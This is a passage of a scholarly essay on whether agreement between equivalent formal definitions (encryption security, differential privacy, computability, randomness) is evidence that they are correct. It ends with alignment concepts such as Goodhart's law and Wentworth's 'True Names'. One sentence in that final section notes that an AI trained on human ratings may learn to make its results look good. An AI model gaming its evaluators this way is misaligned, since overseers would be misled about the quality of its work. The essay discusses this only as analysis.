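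The new definition is strictly stronger than indistinguishability, but a simple scheme satisfies it if one assumes an ideal random hash function H. To encrypt M, the sender picks a random string R as long as the key and sends R together with H(K, R) ⊕ M. For k-bit keys and q requests, the adversary's advantage is at most q²/2^(k−2). With 128-bit keys and 2^40 requests, this bound is 2^−46. In 2002 Black and colleagues knew of no scheme that met the definition without assuming such a hash function.

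Their reason for writing the definition came from another discipline, in which researchers analyze protocols with formal logic and treat encryption as a symbol with rules for manipulating it. Those rules allow a key to be encrypted under itself. Martín Abadi and Rogaway had connected this approach with the computational one by proving that formally equivalent expressions are also indistinguishable to efficient adversaries. The theorem had to assume that no key encrypts itself, directly or through a chain of other keys.

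Black and colleagues suggested that the logicians had captured the intuitive idea of encryption, and that the proviso might be "an artifact of inessential definitional choices" rather than a warning about formal logic. Goldwasser and Micali had recognized the danger much earlier, so the three definitions' agreement didn't hide it from everyone. But the new definition came from a mismatch between two disciplines, which suggests that independent definitions may be most useful where they disagree.

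### Correlated records

The equivalent forms of differential privacy all compare two datasets that differ in one record and are otherwise identical. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that real records are often related. Suppose either all ten members of Alice's household caught a contagious disease or none did. An agency publishes the number of infected people with Laplace noise and ε = 0.5. An observer knows the records of everyone outside the household and accepts a 5% false alarm rate. If only Alice's record were in doubt, the observer would detect her infection with probability 8.2%. Because the household's infections change the count by ten, the actual probability is 96.6%. The release still satisfies the original definition, the pair of inequalities on error rates and the condition on the trade-off function.

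Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, describe an attack of this kind on data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service. They used users' social connections to infer their locations from differentially private results, and concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Frank McSherry, a co-author of the original definition, replied in the comments that this is untrue. The guarantee concerns only the effect of a person's participation, as Dwork had said, and it holds however the records are related. If Alice withdrew from the survey, her data could still be inferred from the other nine records. McSherry asked whether people have a right to suppress a relative's genetic data to keep their own genome secret.

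Mittal answered that system designers often apply differential privacy without asking whether a secret could leak through other people's records, so users may not get the protection they expect. Mittal and McSherry are both right because they describe different guarantees.

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, explain the difference with an example in which a mother, Ada, and her son, Byron, answer a survey about a genetic disease. If we learn that Ada reported the disease, we have reason to think Byron did too. The output's distribution can then change by more than a factor of e^ε, because both records carry information about Ada. If someone instead alters only Ada's entry in the database, Byron's entry stays the same, and the distribution changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

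In probability terms, learning Ada's entry is conditioning, while altering it is an intervention. Requiring that conditioning on one record have only a small effect is strictly stronger than differential privacy. The two are equivalent if the records are independent or if the observer already knows every record but one, so some papers have claimed that differential privacy assumes one of these conditions. Tschantz and colleagues prove that interventions need neither assumption. Differential privacy is equivalent, with the same ε, to requiring that altering one record have only a small effect, whatever the distribution of the records.

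They also criticize the habit of calling an observer who knows all the other records a "strong adversary". Someone who knows the other nine records in Alice's household already knows whether she was infected, so the release adds nothing, while a less informed observer can learn more from it.

The causal account supports McSherry's description of the guarantee. But it is another equivalent definition, so it allows the same release about Alice's household, and Kifer and Machanavajjhala's problem remains. It is useful because it separates Ada's entry, which differential privacy protects, from her health. Altering her genes would affect the output through both her entry and Byron's, so the effect could be as large as 2ε, twice that of changing her entry alone.

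The dispute continues. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) repeats the claim that the original guarantees of differential privacy are meaningful only for independent records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) acknowledges that differential privacy is a property of the mechanism alone, but shows that a differentially private mechanism can still leak a great deal about individuals whose records are correlated.

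Protecting facts about a person, and not just the person's entry, takes a lot of noise or computation. According to *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025), methods that account for known correlations by adding noise need an amount roughly proportional to the length of the data stream. Other definitions, such as Pufferfish, specify what an attacker might believe beforehand. Calculating the right amount of noise for them is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find an efficient general method.

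Repairs can also introduce new flaws. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* discusses a definition under which a release is private if a simulator can imitate it without seeing Alice's record. If every record has a duplicate, the simulator can copy Alice's record from its duplicate, so publishing the entire dataset counts as private.

### One person with many records

The definitions also leave open what a record is. Suppose a clinic's dataset has one record per visit, and the clinic publishes the number of visits for addiction treatment with Laplace noise and ε = 0.1. An observer knows how often Alice came, and knows that either all her visits were for addiction treatment or none were. The observer also knows everyone else's records. The protection then depends on how many visits she made:

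| Alice's visits | ε for all her visits together | Observer's power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 36.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 96.6% |

The clinic can truthfully claim ε = 0.1 in every row. To give a person with 20 visits that level of protection, it would need to raise the standard deviation of the noise from about 14 visits to about 283, or count only a few visits per person. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, recommends that the unit of privacy be a person rather than a single event. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that researchers state exactly which data the guarantee covers, because the definition of an individual's data point varies between papers.

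An equivalence proof cannot determine which datasets should count as neighbors. The proof that connects differential privacy with error rates in hypothesis testing compares the outputs on two datasets, and it holds however the two are related. Suppose an agency calls two datasets neighbors only if they are identical. Publishing every record in full, which protects nobody, then satisfies the original definition with ε = 0. It also satisfies the testing version, because no observer can tell two identical datasets apart.

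### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

Koblitz and Menezes regard such omissions as typical of security definitions. The standard definitions for shared-key encryption, for example, assume that the adversary submits a whole message before seeing any of its encryption. The four definitions that Bellare, Desai and colleagues compared in 1997 all make this assumption. Joux, Martinet and Valette noticed that a smart card may encrypt a message block by block and return each result immediately. In CBC mode, an adversary that has seen the last ciphertext block can choose the next message block to test a guess about an earlier one. CBC is therefore insecure against this adversary, although it is secure against one that must submit whole messages.

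The classic definitions also considered only one user. Suppose an attack has a one in a billion chance of succeeding against any given user, and the attacker can try it on ten million users for about the same effort. The attack then has about a 1% chance of succeeding against at least one of them. A proof for a single user usually extends to many, but its guarantee may weaken in proportion to the number of users.

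Some threats were missed because people later used existing tools in new ways. The standard definition for digital signatures dates from 1984, when nobody expected an adversary to claim someone else's signature as its own. In an online lottery, a cheat might construct a new key under which the winner's signature also appears to be the cheat's. Some signature schemes that meet the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015 researchers found such an attack on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. The attack would have let an adversary obtain a valid certificate for any site, but the developers fixed the protocol before using it.

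Koblitz and Menezes list deficient definitions for 13 more types of protocol. They quote Victor Shoup's claim that a proof leaves attackers only a "full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem", and say that history has proved this claim wrong "again and again". They object to the hype that often accompanies proofs, but don't reject proofs themselves. They argue that protocol designers should also look for attacks directly and add safety margins that no definition requires.

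Goldreich answered an earlier paper by Koblitz and Menezes on provable security several years before they published their critique of definitions. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), he argues that cryptography needs rigorous analysis more than other sciences do, because the attacks that cause harm are usually those the designer didn't expect. A designer's intuition is a poor guide to what a clever opponent will do, so definitions should limit the adversary's computing power but assume nothing about its strategy. Goldreich blames "inadequate definitions" for the failures of systems with valid proofs.

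Goldreich also defends contrived counterexamples. Koblitz and Menezes tend to find them reassuring, because a contrived counterexample suggests that nobody has found a natural one. Unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived but later harmed real systems.

Koblitz and Menezes show that a valid proof under an elegant definition often fails to cover attacks that matter. Most of their cases concern a single definition that hadn't been compared with an independent one, so they are less informative about equivalence. Koblitz and Menezes also don't compare how often definitions with and without equivalence theorems turned out to omit something. Their cases therefore show that agreement between definitions doesn't rule out an omission, but not whether it makes one less likely.

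Goldreich's defense is persuasive about method. Black and colleagues, for example, dealt with key-dependent messages by writing a more demanding definition and proving a scheme secure under it. But limiting only the adversary's computing power doesn't determine what it can observe, since an adversary can have a clock without computing any faster.

Goldreich also accepts that rigorous analysis can't justify a discipline's basic models, and that whether a model is "reasonable" is a matter of intuition. This also applies to equivalence theorems, which compare definitions after researchers have chosen a threat model, which specifies what the adversary can do and what the system must protect. Once a designer has decided that attackers see only ciphertexts, the equivalence between semantic security and indistinguishability makes it safe to prove only the latter. The designer still has to study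 the device to find out whether attackers can also measure how long it takes to run.

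## What agreement between definitions is evidence of

Agreement between definitions may make it more likely that they are correct, but it doesn't guarantee it, because equivalent definitions can share an omission. Logicians have used agreement as evidence for definitions of computability since 1936, fifty years before Micali and colleagues did so for definitions of security. *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1* (Chen, 2026) uses the term "confluence argument" for any argument that treats the equivalence of several definitions as evidence for something further.

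### Computability, the model case

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could decide which formulas are provable in a standard system of logic. Finding a working method would have settled the question, but to prove that none exists, they had to define "mechanical method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea as a finite list of exact instructions that a person with paper and pencil could follow to the end without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

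Three definitions of computability appeared within a few years. Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene worked with λ-definable functions, which are computed by repeatedly substituting symbols. Kurt Gödel defined recursive functions, whose values follow from a set of equations. Turing described a machine that moves along a paper tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Church and Kleene proved that the λ-definable functions are exactly the recursive ones, and Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this class contains every function a person could compute mechanically. Conversely, a person can compute any function in the class by following a Turing machine's rules by hand.

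Church wrote in 1936 that the equivalence of two "widely different" definitions strengthened his case that they captured the informal idea. By 1952 Kleene could list several more equivalent definitions, and he took them as a strong sign that the class of functions they defined was fundamental. He considered the agreement between λ-definability and recursiveness strong evidence, but agreement between slightly different versions of λ-definability was evidence "of less weight".

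The definitions could have failed to agree. As Chen recounts, Church had almost convinced himself that λ-definitions couldn't express subtracting one from a number, until Kleene found a way in 1932. After that, every computable function they tried turned out to be λ-definable. Gödel still called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that he would prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel offered that seemed even partly satisfactory. Gödel presented the recursive functions in lectures in 1934, and Church and Kleene proved them equivalent to the λ-definable functions, confirming the prediction Church had made before seeing Gödel's definition.

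Gödel was still not convinced, even about his own definition. According to Kleene, he accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's work. Turing had started from a person doing a calculation and listed that person's limits. They can recognize only finitely many symbols, see only a few squares of paper at once, move their attention only a limited distance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind. Turing then showed that a machine could do anything a person can do within these limits. He made this argument without mentioning any other definition. In 1946 Gödel praised Turing's concept for not depending on the formalism chosen, but he gave that as the reason it was important, and he had already accepted that it was correct.

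Others have given reasons to think the equivalence was weak evidence. The logician Georg Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich call the equivalence argument "weak" and point to an earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, introduced in 1923. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that a person can compute mechanically but that isn't primitive recursive. Yet this mistaken candidate also has equivalent definitions. For example, the primitive recursive functions are exactly those that a program can compute when the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts.

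### Uses of agreement that don't require correctness

Chen surveys how mathematicians use such equivalences and finds that they often aren't arguing that a definition is correct. Sometimes they just take one equivalence as a reason to expect another. Emil Post, who published a definition of computation in 1936, predicted in the same paper that it would prove equivalent to the others. Chen accepts that such predictions are mostly ordinary induction from past cases.

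Agreement between definitions also provides what Chen calls rigor assurance. Authors in computability theory usually describe an algorithm in words and leave out the program. They often call this a proof "by Church's thesis", but Chen argues that the assurance comes from the agreement between definitions and doesn't require the thesis. Confidence comes partly from past success in turning such descriptions into formal programs, and partly from the many equivalent definitions, because a reader who formalizes the description in an unusual way can still expect the difference to be harmless. Some authors do the same for computations with infinitely many steps, where there is hardly any informal idea for a definition to match.

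Chen contrasts this with coding invariance, the assurance that a result isn't an artifact of how someone represented the problem. Suppose a program must decide whether a map has a route along its roads that visits every town exactly once. This is normally very hard. It becomes easy if the map lists the towns in the order of such a route whenever one exists, because the program only has to check the list. If several reasonable representations give the same result, the result is less likely to be due to the choice of representation.

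If a field corrects every definition that disagrees with the others, its definitions will end up agreeing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a count of them suggests. For example, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani published one of the earliest definitions of a quantum Turing machine in 1993, and they put no restriction on the numbers that govern the machine's transitions. One could therefore hide the answers to an uncomputable problem in the digits of such a number, and Leonard Adleman and colleagues proved that these machines could decide sets that no ordinary computer can. In 1997 Bernstein and Vazirani restricted the numbers to efficiently computable ones, which restored the agreement with ordinary Turing machines. There was a good reason for the correction apart from the agreement, since nobody could build a machine with an uncomputable number in it without already knowing the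 answers.

Chen leaves three more philosophical uses of agreement to a second paper: as evidence that a concept's formalization is correct, that a line of research is fruitful, or that a definition is robust. That paper doesn't seem to have appeared. Chen's March 2026 CV lists it as a manuscript in progress, and PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists only the first part. Chen's dissertation, *Confluence and Classification*, describes the various purposes as "largely orthogonal to each other", so evidence for one needn't support another.

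The theorems about encryption give the clearest support for fruitfulness. They let designers prove indistinguishability and users rely on semantic security, so each group can work with the definition that suits it. This is also close to rigor assurance, in which Chen includes translation between the languages of different fields. However, cryptographers can't assume that such translations will always work. They assumed this for homomorphic encryption, and schemes in use turned out to leak their keys.

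Support for robustness is mixed. In deterministic encryption, it makes no difference whether the adversary tries to learn a long string or the answer to a yes-or-no question. But the 1986 theorem failed for the original definitions because of what Sloan considered minor technical choices. A result that depends on such choices lacks coding invariance in its original form. Micali and colleagues claimed correctness, which needs a further argument.

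### Squeezing an informal idea between two formal ones

Kreisel, who doubted the equivalence argument, offered a different way to connect an informal idea with a formal one. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church’s Thesis Again*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Find a precise condition S that is clearly sufficient: anything that meets S falls under the informal idea.
2. Find a precise condition N that is clearly necessary: anything that falls under the informal idea meets N.
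3. Prove that anything that meets N also meets S.

Every case that meets S fits the informal idea, and every case that fits the informal idea meets N. The theorem proves that every case that meets N also meets S, so all three cover exactly the same cases. The first two claims are easy to establish and show little without the theorem. For example, any adult over seven feet six is tall, and every tall adult is over four feet six, but most adults are between those heights, so these two facts don't determine which of them are tall.

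Kreisel's own example was logical validity. An argument is valid in virtue of its form if no reinterpretation of its non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false, but it's unclear which reinterpretations this allows. The sufficient condition S is having a proof in a standard system of logic, since each rule of the system is plainly valid. The necessary condition N is having no counterexample among the natural numbers, since an argument with such a counterexample is plainly invalid. A version of Gödel's completeness theorem shows that N implies S for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The vagueness about reinterpretations therefore doesn't affect which first-order arguments are valid.

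Smith argues, against most logicians, that the same can be done for computability, but only after one sharpens the everyday idea of what "can be computed" into computation by a step-by-step procedure, with no limit on time or paper. The everyday idea doesn't specify who does the computing or how much time they have. Smith uses recursiveness for S and looks for N in limits like those Turing listed. He thinks Turing's own version is too strict, because people add and discard sheets of paper as they work, while the machine's tape has a fixed shape.

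The theorem about semantic security and indistinguishability fits this pattern well. The first step is to sharpen "secure" to mean that, whatever the message, an efficient eavesdropper can learn only its length from the ciphertext. Semantic security is a good candidate for S, because if an eavesdropper can't learn any function of the message, it is hard to see what else there is to learn. Indistinguishability is a good candidate for N, because if an eavesdropper can tell an encrypted "north" from an encrypted "south", the ciphertext has revealed something. The third step is the theorem that indistinguishability implies semantic security.

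Read this way, the theorem supports correctness better than agreement alone would. The support comes from the direct arguments that one definition is sufficient and the other necessary, so it doesn't matter that the same two people wrote both. It also doesn't depend on Yao's definition, the most independent of the three.

But the squeeze captures only an idealized notion of security. Both definitions constrain a scheme only for large enough values of the security parameter n. A scheme that sends messages in plain text for every n up to a million, and encrypts properly after that, satisfies both. It is useless with a 128-bit key, so semantic security isn't sufficient for security in practice. Indistinguishability isn't necessary either. A scheme that allows an advantage of 1/n^100 fails the definition because that advantage isn't negligible, but for n = 128 it is 2^−700, which is too small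 to matter to any user. Smith's notion of computability is similarly idealized, since it ignores how long a computation takes. Logicians can accept this more easily than users of cryptography can, because they are asking what is possible in principle.

The sharpened idea also leaves out every attacker who does more than read ciphertexts. One could sharpen it again for an attacker who can request decryptions and try another squeezing argument, but a designer can't use such an argument to decide which attacker to plan for.

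A squeezing argument is harder to make for privacy. Differential privacy isn't clearly necessary, because publishing a country's exact population violates it and few people would call that an invasion of privacy. It isn't clearly sufficient either, because the release that exposed Alice's household satisfied it. Dalenius's condition, that a database should reveal nothing new about anyone, is a better candidate for S, but no useful database meets it, so the gap between S and N remains open.

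A squeeze is only as convincing as its first two steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about deriving Church's thesis from axioms. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved a version of the thesis from four axioms about computation, but their proof can persuade only readers who already accept that the axioms describe computation satisfactorily.

### Randomness, where two definitions each have equivalents

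Unlike computability, randomness has serious rival definitions, although its leading definition also has several equivalents. Suppose a fair coin is tossed fifty times, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. The sequence 010101… looks less random than an irregular one, but Zaffora Blando (2015) points out in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales* that both have the same probability, 2^−50. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't explain why one looks less random. Algorithmic randomness is an attempt to explain this in terms of what a computer could do with the sequence.

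In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind, based on the idea that a random sequence should be typical. Later researchers started from the idea that a random sequence should be incompressible, so that no program much shorter than the sequence's opening digits can produce them, or that it should be unpredictable, so that no gambler betting on the next digit can win without limit. With suitable details, all three definitions pick out the same sequences. Franklin and Porter (2019), in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*, therefore call Martin-Löf's definition robust. They also note that changing one of its technical details often produces a definition that isn't equivalent, so the agreement could easily have failed.

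Claus-Peter Schnorr proved the equivalence with gambling himself but still rejected Martin-Löf's definition. That definition rules out a sequence if some betting strategy's winnings on it grow without limit, even if the gambler can only approximate the strategy from below. Schnorr thought a sequence should count as non-random only if some effective procedure could reveal the failure, so he required the strategy to be computable and the winnings to grow fast enough for someone to notice. This rules out fewer sequences, so every Martin-Löf random sequence is Schnorr random, but the converse is false.

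The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* cautiously favors Martin-Löf's definition, partly because Schnorr's seems less robust. However, Schnorr's definition also has equivalents in terms of betting and incompressibility. In calculus, a computable function of one kind has a slope at exactly the Martin-Löf random points, while one of a related kind has a slope at exactly the Schnorr random points. Each definition therefore has its own group of equivalents, and the two groups disagree about what is random. At most one group can be the single correct account of randomness, so having equivalents isn't enough to show that a definition is correct.

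The more persuasive objection to Schnorr's definition is that some sequences it counts as random allow a gambler to pick out, by a computable rule, a subsequence in which heads and tails don't come up equally often. Long before either definition, Richard von Mises had required that no gambling system should work against a random sequence, and a sequence that fails this test is hard to call random. This objection rests on a direct comparison between the definition and the informal idea of randomness, as Turing's analysis did for computation.

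Zaffora Blando finds that none of Martin-Löf's definition, Schnorr's, and a third, stricter one has a convincing claim to be the only correct one, and recommends accepting several. Cryptographers are in a similar position, since Sloan's three definitions agree on one notion for messages chosen before the key and one for messages chosen after it.

Franklin and Porter mention another reason for caution, which is that researchers in this field tend to study definitions that have several equivalents and neglect the rest. This is a sensible way to choose topics, but someone who looks only at the definitions that get studied will overestimate how remarkable it is to have equivalents.

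### How much agreement should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much the strength of agreement as evidence depends on whether the two definitions are independent. Suppose a researcher thinks a new definition of security has a 0.3 probability of being correct, meaning that it matches what people want from security. Someone then proves that a second definition is equivalent to it. Let the probability of this agreement be 0.8 if the first definition is correct. It is below 1 because the second definition might be wrong.

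If the first definition is incorrect, the second agrees only if it is wrong in exactly the same way. For definitions that people reached independently, let the probability of this be 0.1. If both came from the same model of what an adversary can do, they are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, so let it be 0.6. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works. For independent definitions, the probability that the first definition is correct becomes

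0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77.

For definitions that share a model, it becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.42) = 0.36.

| | Independent definitions | Definitions that share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreement if the first is correct | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of agreement if it is incorrect | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability that it is correct, after agreement | 0.77 | 0.36 |
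| Probability that it is correct, after a separation | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Agreement multiplies the odds of correctness by 8 for the independent definitions but only by 1⅓ for the others. A separation also changes the probability more when the definitions are independent. If the starting probability were 0.05 instead of 0.3, agreement between independent definitions would raise it only to 0.30.

Adjusting the definitions weakens the evidence in the same way. Suppose the researcher can revise the second definition until it matches the first, so that agreement has probability 0.95 if the first definition is correct and 0.8 if it isn't. Agreement then raises the probability of correctness from 0.3 to only 0.34.

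Adding more definitions provides limited evidence if they can all share the same mistake, which is Kreisel's worry about systematic error. Suppose the 0.1 in the table comes entirely from mistakes so natural that every later definition would repeat them. The probability of such a mistake is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability of correctness can't rise above 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 0.81, however many further definitions agree.

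For the 1986 definitions, the right column depends on the kind of mistake. Yao started from data compression, so he was unlikely to repeat a mistake that Goldwasser and Micali had made about what it means to learn something from a ciphertext. For such mistakes, 0.1 may be reasonable, and the theorem can be fairly good evidence about what it means to hide a message from an eavesdropper. But all three definitions describe an attacker who sees only public keys and ciphertexts. If the mistake is to forget that an attacker can also time the device, the definitions will agree whether or not they are correct, so the theorem is no evidence that designers need only worry about eavesdroppers.

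Agreement between definitions can be evidence, and can be assigned a probability, even though the equivalence is necessarily true. Part of the evidence is the historical fact that Yao, who started from data compression, wrote down a definition equivalent to Goldwasser and Micali's. He could have written a different one, so even someone who knew every theorem in advance could learn something from which definitions people propose.

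People also don't know every theorem in advance. Suppose two accountants add up the same receipts by different methods and both get $4,812. The sum of those numbers is a necessary truth, but their agreement is still good evidence that neither made a mistake. Scott Aaronson, whom Chen quotes, made a similar argument in 2016 for the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Researchers had shown that thousands of problems are easy to solve and that thousands of others are as hard as any whose solutions are easy to check. A single problem in both groups would have refuted the conjecture, and researchers had found none. That is evidence for the conjecture, even though the conjecture is necessarily true if it is true.

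### Hudson's case against convergence

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, argues that there is no advantage in reaching the same result by several different procedures. Hudson discusses testimony and experiments, but the argument from equivalent definitions has the same form as the arguments Hudson rejects. Two procedures give the same result, so the result is probably true. For definitions, the procedures are different ways of analyzing security, and the result is that a certain class of systems is the secure one.

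One of Hudson's objections is that such arguments count trivial variety as evidence. The usual Bayesian version requires the procedures to be independent once we assume the result is true. Hudson claims that running the same experiment again a little later meets this requirement. A scientist could then raise the probability of a result as far as it can go just by repeating one experiment, which is absurd.

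This objection is weaker than it looks. Two readings from a thermometer that is two degrees too high aren't independent, even given the true temperature, because the same fault affects both, so the Bayesian argument doesn't apply to them. Hudson partly acknowledges this by blaming the problem on common causes. The objection hardly arises for definitions. Repeating a measurement can average out random errors, but a definition has none, so restating it adds no evidence.

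Hudson's discussion of witnesses is more troubling. Suppose ten witnesses report the same six-character license plate. With 36 letters and digits there are about 2.2 billion possible plates, so they didn't all guess it. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded from cases like this that such agreement is strong evidence even if no single witness is reliable. But Hudson imagines a driver with a trick plate that shows false characters. The witnesses still agree, because they all have normal eyesight and saw the same false plate. Their agreement shows only that they had something in common, not that their reports are true.

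Two definitions of security are very unlikely to match by luck, so their agreement needs an explanation. They may both be correct, or they may rely on the same picture of the attacker, which is the case in the table column containing 0.6. In 2001, for example, anyone who pictured a server that only accepts or rejects a message would have missed the attacks on padding, whichever definition they wrote.

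Hudson goes further and concludes that diversity is useless, because if the procedures are reliable, one could just repeat the best of them, and if they aren't, their agreement proves nothing. Hudson adds that people in the sixteenth century could conclude by several routes, each fairly reasonable at the time, that the sun goes around the earth. But this example shows only that agreement doesn't guarantee truth, and evidence can make a claim more probable without making it certain. Diversity helps because it makes some shared mistakes less likely. For example, a reading from a second thermometer of a different design is better evidence than a second reading from the first, even though both thermometers might be too close to the same radiator.

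Instead of convergence, Hudson recommends using different procedures to discover different properties of the same thing. We recognize an apple better by its taste, color and texture together than by tasting it three times. A theorem about equivalent definitions has value on this view too. It shows that a scheme with any one of these properties has all three: it hides every function of a message, no one can tell its ciphertexts apart, and its ciphertexts don't help anyone compress the messages. Each definition adds a fact about the same schemes, and nobody has to infer that the definitions are correct.

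Hudson also recommends looking for observations that don't fit. Galileo found moons that circle Jupiter, which contradicted the belief that everything circles the earth. Cryptographers can similarly look for separations, as Boneh and colleagues did when they found that a functional encryption scheme could satisfy the indistinguishability definition while publishing its messages. One such example can be more informative than another proof that definitions agree.

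### When agreement is informative

The calculation suggests looking for features that would make agreement unlikely if the definitions were wrong. A reader can usually check four of them: the definitions have different origins, the proof isn't trivial, nobody adjusted the definitions to make them agree, and the agreement had a real chance of failing. The first three are useful mainly as signs of the fourth.

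| Definitions | Different origins | Non-trivial proof | No adjustment | Real chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-definability and Turing machines | Yes | Yes, but quick for Turing | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic security and indistinguishability | No, same authors | Yes, though later proofs are short | One small repair | Some |
| Yao's definition and indistinguishability | Yes | Yes | No, several repairs | Yes |
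| Differential privacy and limits on error rates | No, one translates the other | No | Yes | Almost none |

Different origins matter because people who start from the same assumptions tend to make the same mistakes. The test is whether either author could have missed something the other included. Work from different disciplines doesn't necessarily pass. Statisticians, for example, were restating an existing definition when they described differential privacy in their own terms. Yao measured something different from Goldwasser and Micali, but he made the same assumptions about what an observer could see.

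The difficulty of the proof is the least reliable sign of whether an equivalence is surprising. If the proof takes one line of algebra, anyone could have seen that the definitions would agree. But a proof may be easy to write once someone has the idea, even if nobody could have predicted the result. Kleene called it "a simple matter" to prove that the λ-definable functions are the recursive ones. A hard proof may also have an unsurprising conclusion. Chen quotes the mathematician Su Gao, who says that different ways to represent certain mathematical spaces always turn out to be equivalent, even when the proof is difficult. A better test is whether an expert who saw both definitions before the proof would have been willing to bet against their equivalence.

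Adjusting a definition doesn't always destroy the evidence. Bernstein and Vazirani, like Sloan, had reasons for their main changes other than the agreement. If someone who had never heard of the other definition would have made the same change, the agreement afterward is still informative.

The best sign that equivalent definitions could have failed to agree is that some similar definitions are not equivalent. Small changes to Martin-Löf's definition of randomness often break its equivalence with the others, and the primitive recursive functions do not include every computable function. Outside encryption, Hsiao and colleagues showed that measures of randomness based on compression and on indistinguishability can differ greatly.

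Researchers could strengthen such evidence by following Church's example with Gödel. They could publish a definition, ask people from another field to write their own without seeing it, and say in advance that the two will be equivalent. A proof of equivalence would then count for more because nobody could have adjusted the definitions to match, and a separation would show the researchers where to look for a mistake.

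## Alignment concepts with partial agreement: coherent agency and natural latents

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, also rely on informal ideas that need formalizing, such as "agent", "goal" and "concept". In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why a rough formalization may not be enough. In one story, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made, and it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded weight instead, it made huge lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want stops doing so once someone optimizes hard for it. An AI trained to get good ratings from people may likewise learn to make its results look good.

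Wentworth calls a formalization that holds up under such optimization a "True Name". His example is a device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but a clever adversary still extracts information with more advanced statistics. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can always tell whether the signal was 0. If the designers instead ensure zero mutual information, meaning that seeing one signal doesn't reduce uncertainty about the other, no analysis of the leak can reveal anything about the internal signals.

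Zero mutual information between a message and its ciphertext is equivalent to Shannon's perfect secrecy, because both conditions mean that the message and ciphertext are statistically independent. A True Name is therefore much like a security definition that covers every adversary. But cryptographers specify what an adversary can see and how long it can run, while Wentworth asks for robustness to "lots of optimization pressure" without setting such limits.

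A True Name can be approximate. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best option. A proxy is dangerous when it is accurate for familiar options but badly wrong for unusual ones, which an optimizer is likely to find.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, by proof and experiment, that systems that satisfy it also have the other properties people expect. He also thinks researchers should be able to start from many different instances of a concept and arrive at the same formalization. Micali and colleagues made a similar argument for their definitions of security.

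### Four theorems about expected utility

Alignment researchers have most often claimed this kind of agreement for rational agency. An agent maximizes expected utility if we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that a sufficiently advanced AI will look to us at least approximately like such an agent.

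Yudkowsky argues that agents who deviate from this pattern defeat themselves. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. They call a strategy dominated if another available strategy would have been better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

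Inconsistent beliefs can cause similar losses. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails would trade an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the bet at (0.6 + 0.7) × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands.

Yudkowsky then argues from agreement. Many theorems are "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and no rival to expected utility has comparable support. The main theorems have quite different assumptions and conclusions, however:

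| Result | Assumes | Concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Known probabilities, and preferences that satisfy four axioms | The agent ranks gambles by expected utility |
| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The agent ranks options by expected utility, using probabilities derived from its preferences |
| Dutch-book arguments | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | Someone can sell it bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its beliefs break the rules of probability |
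| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over results | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
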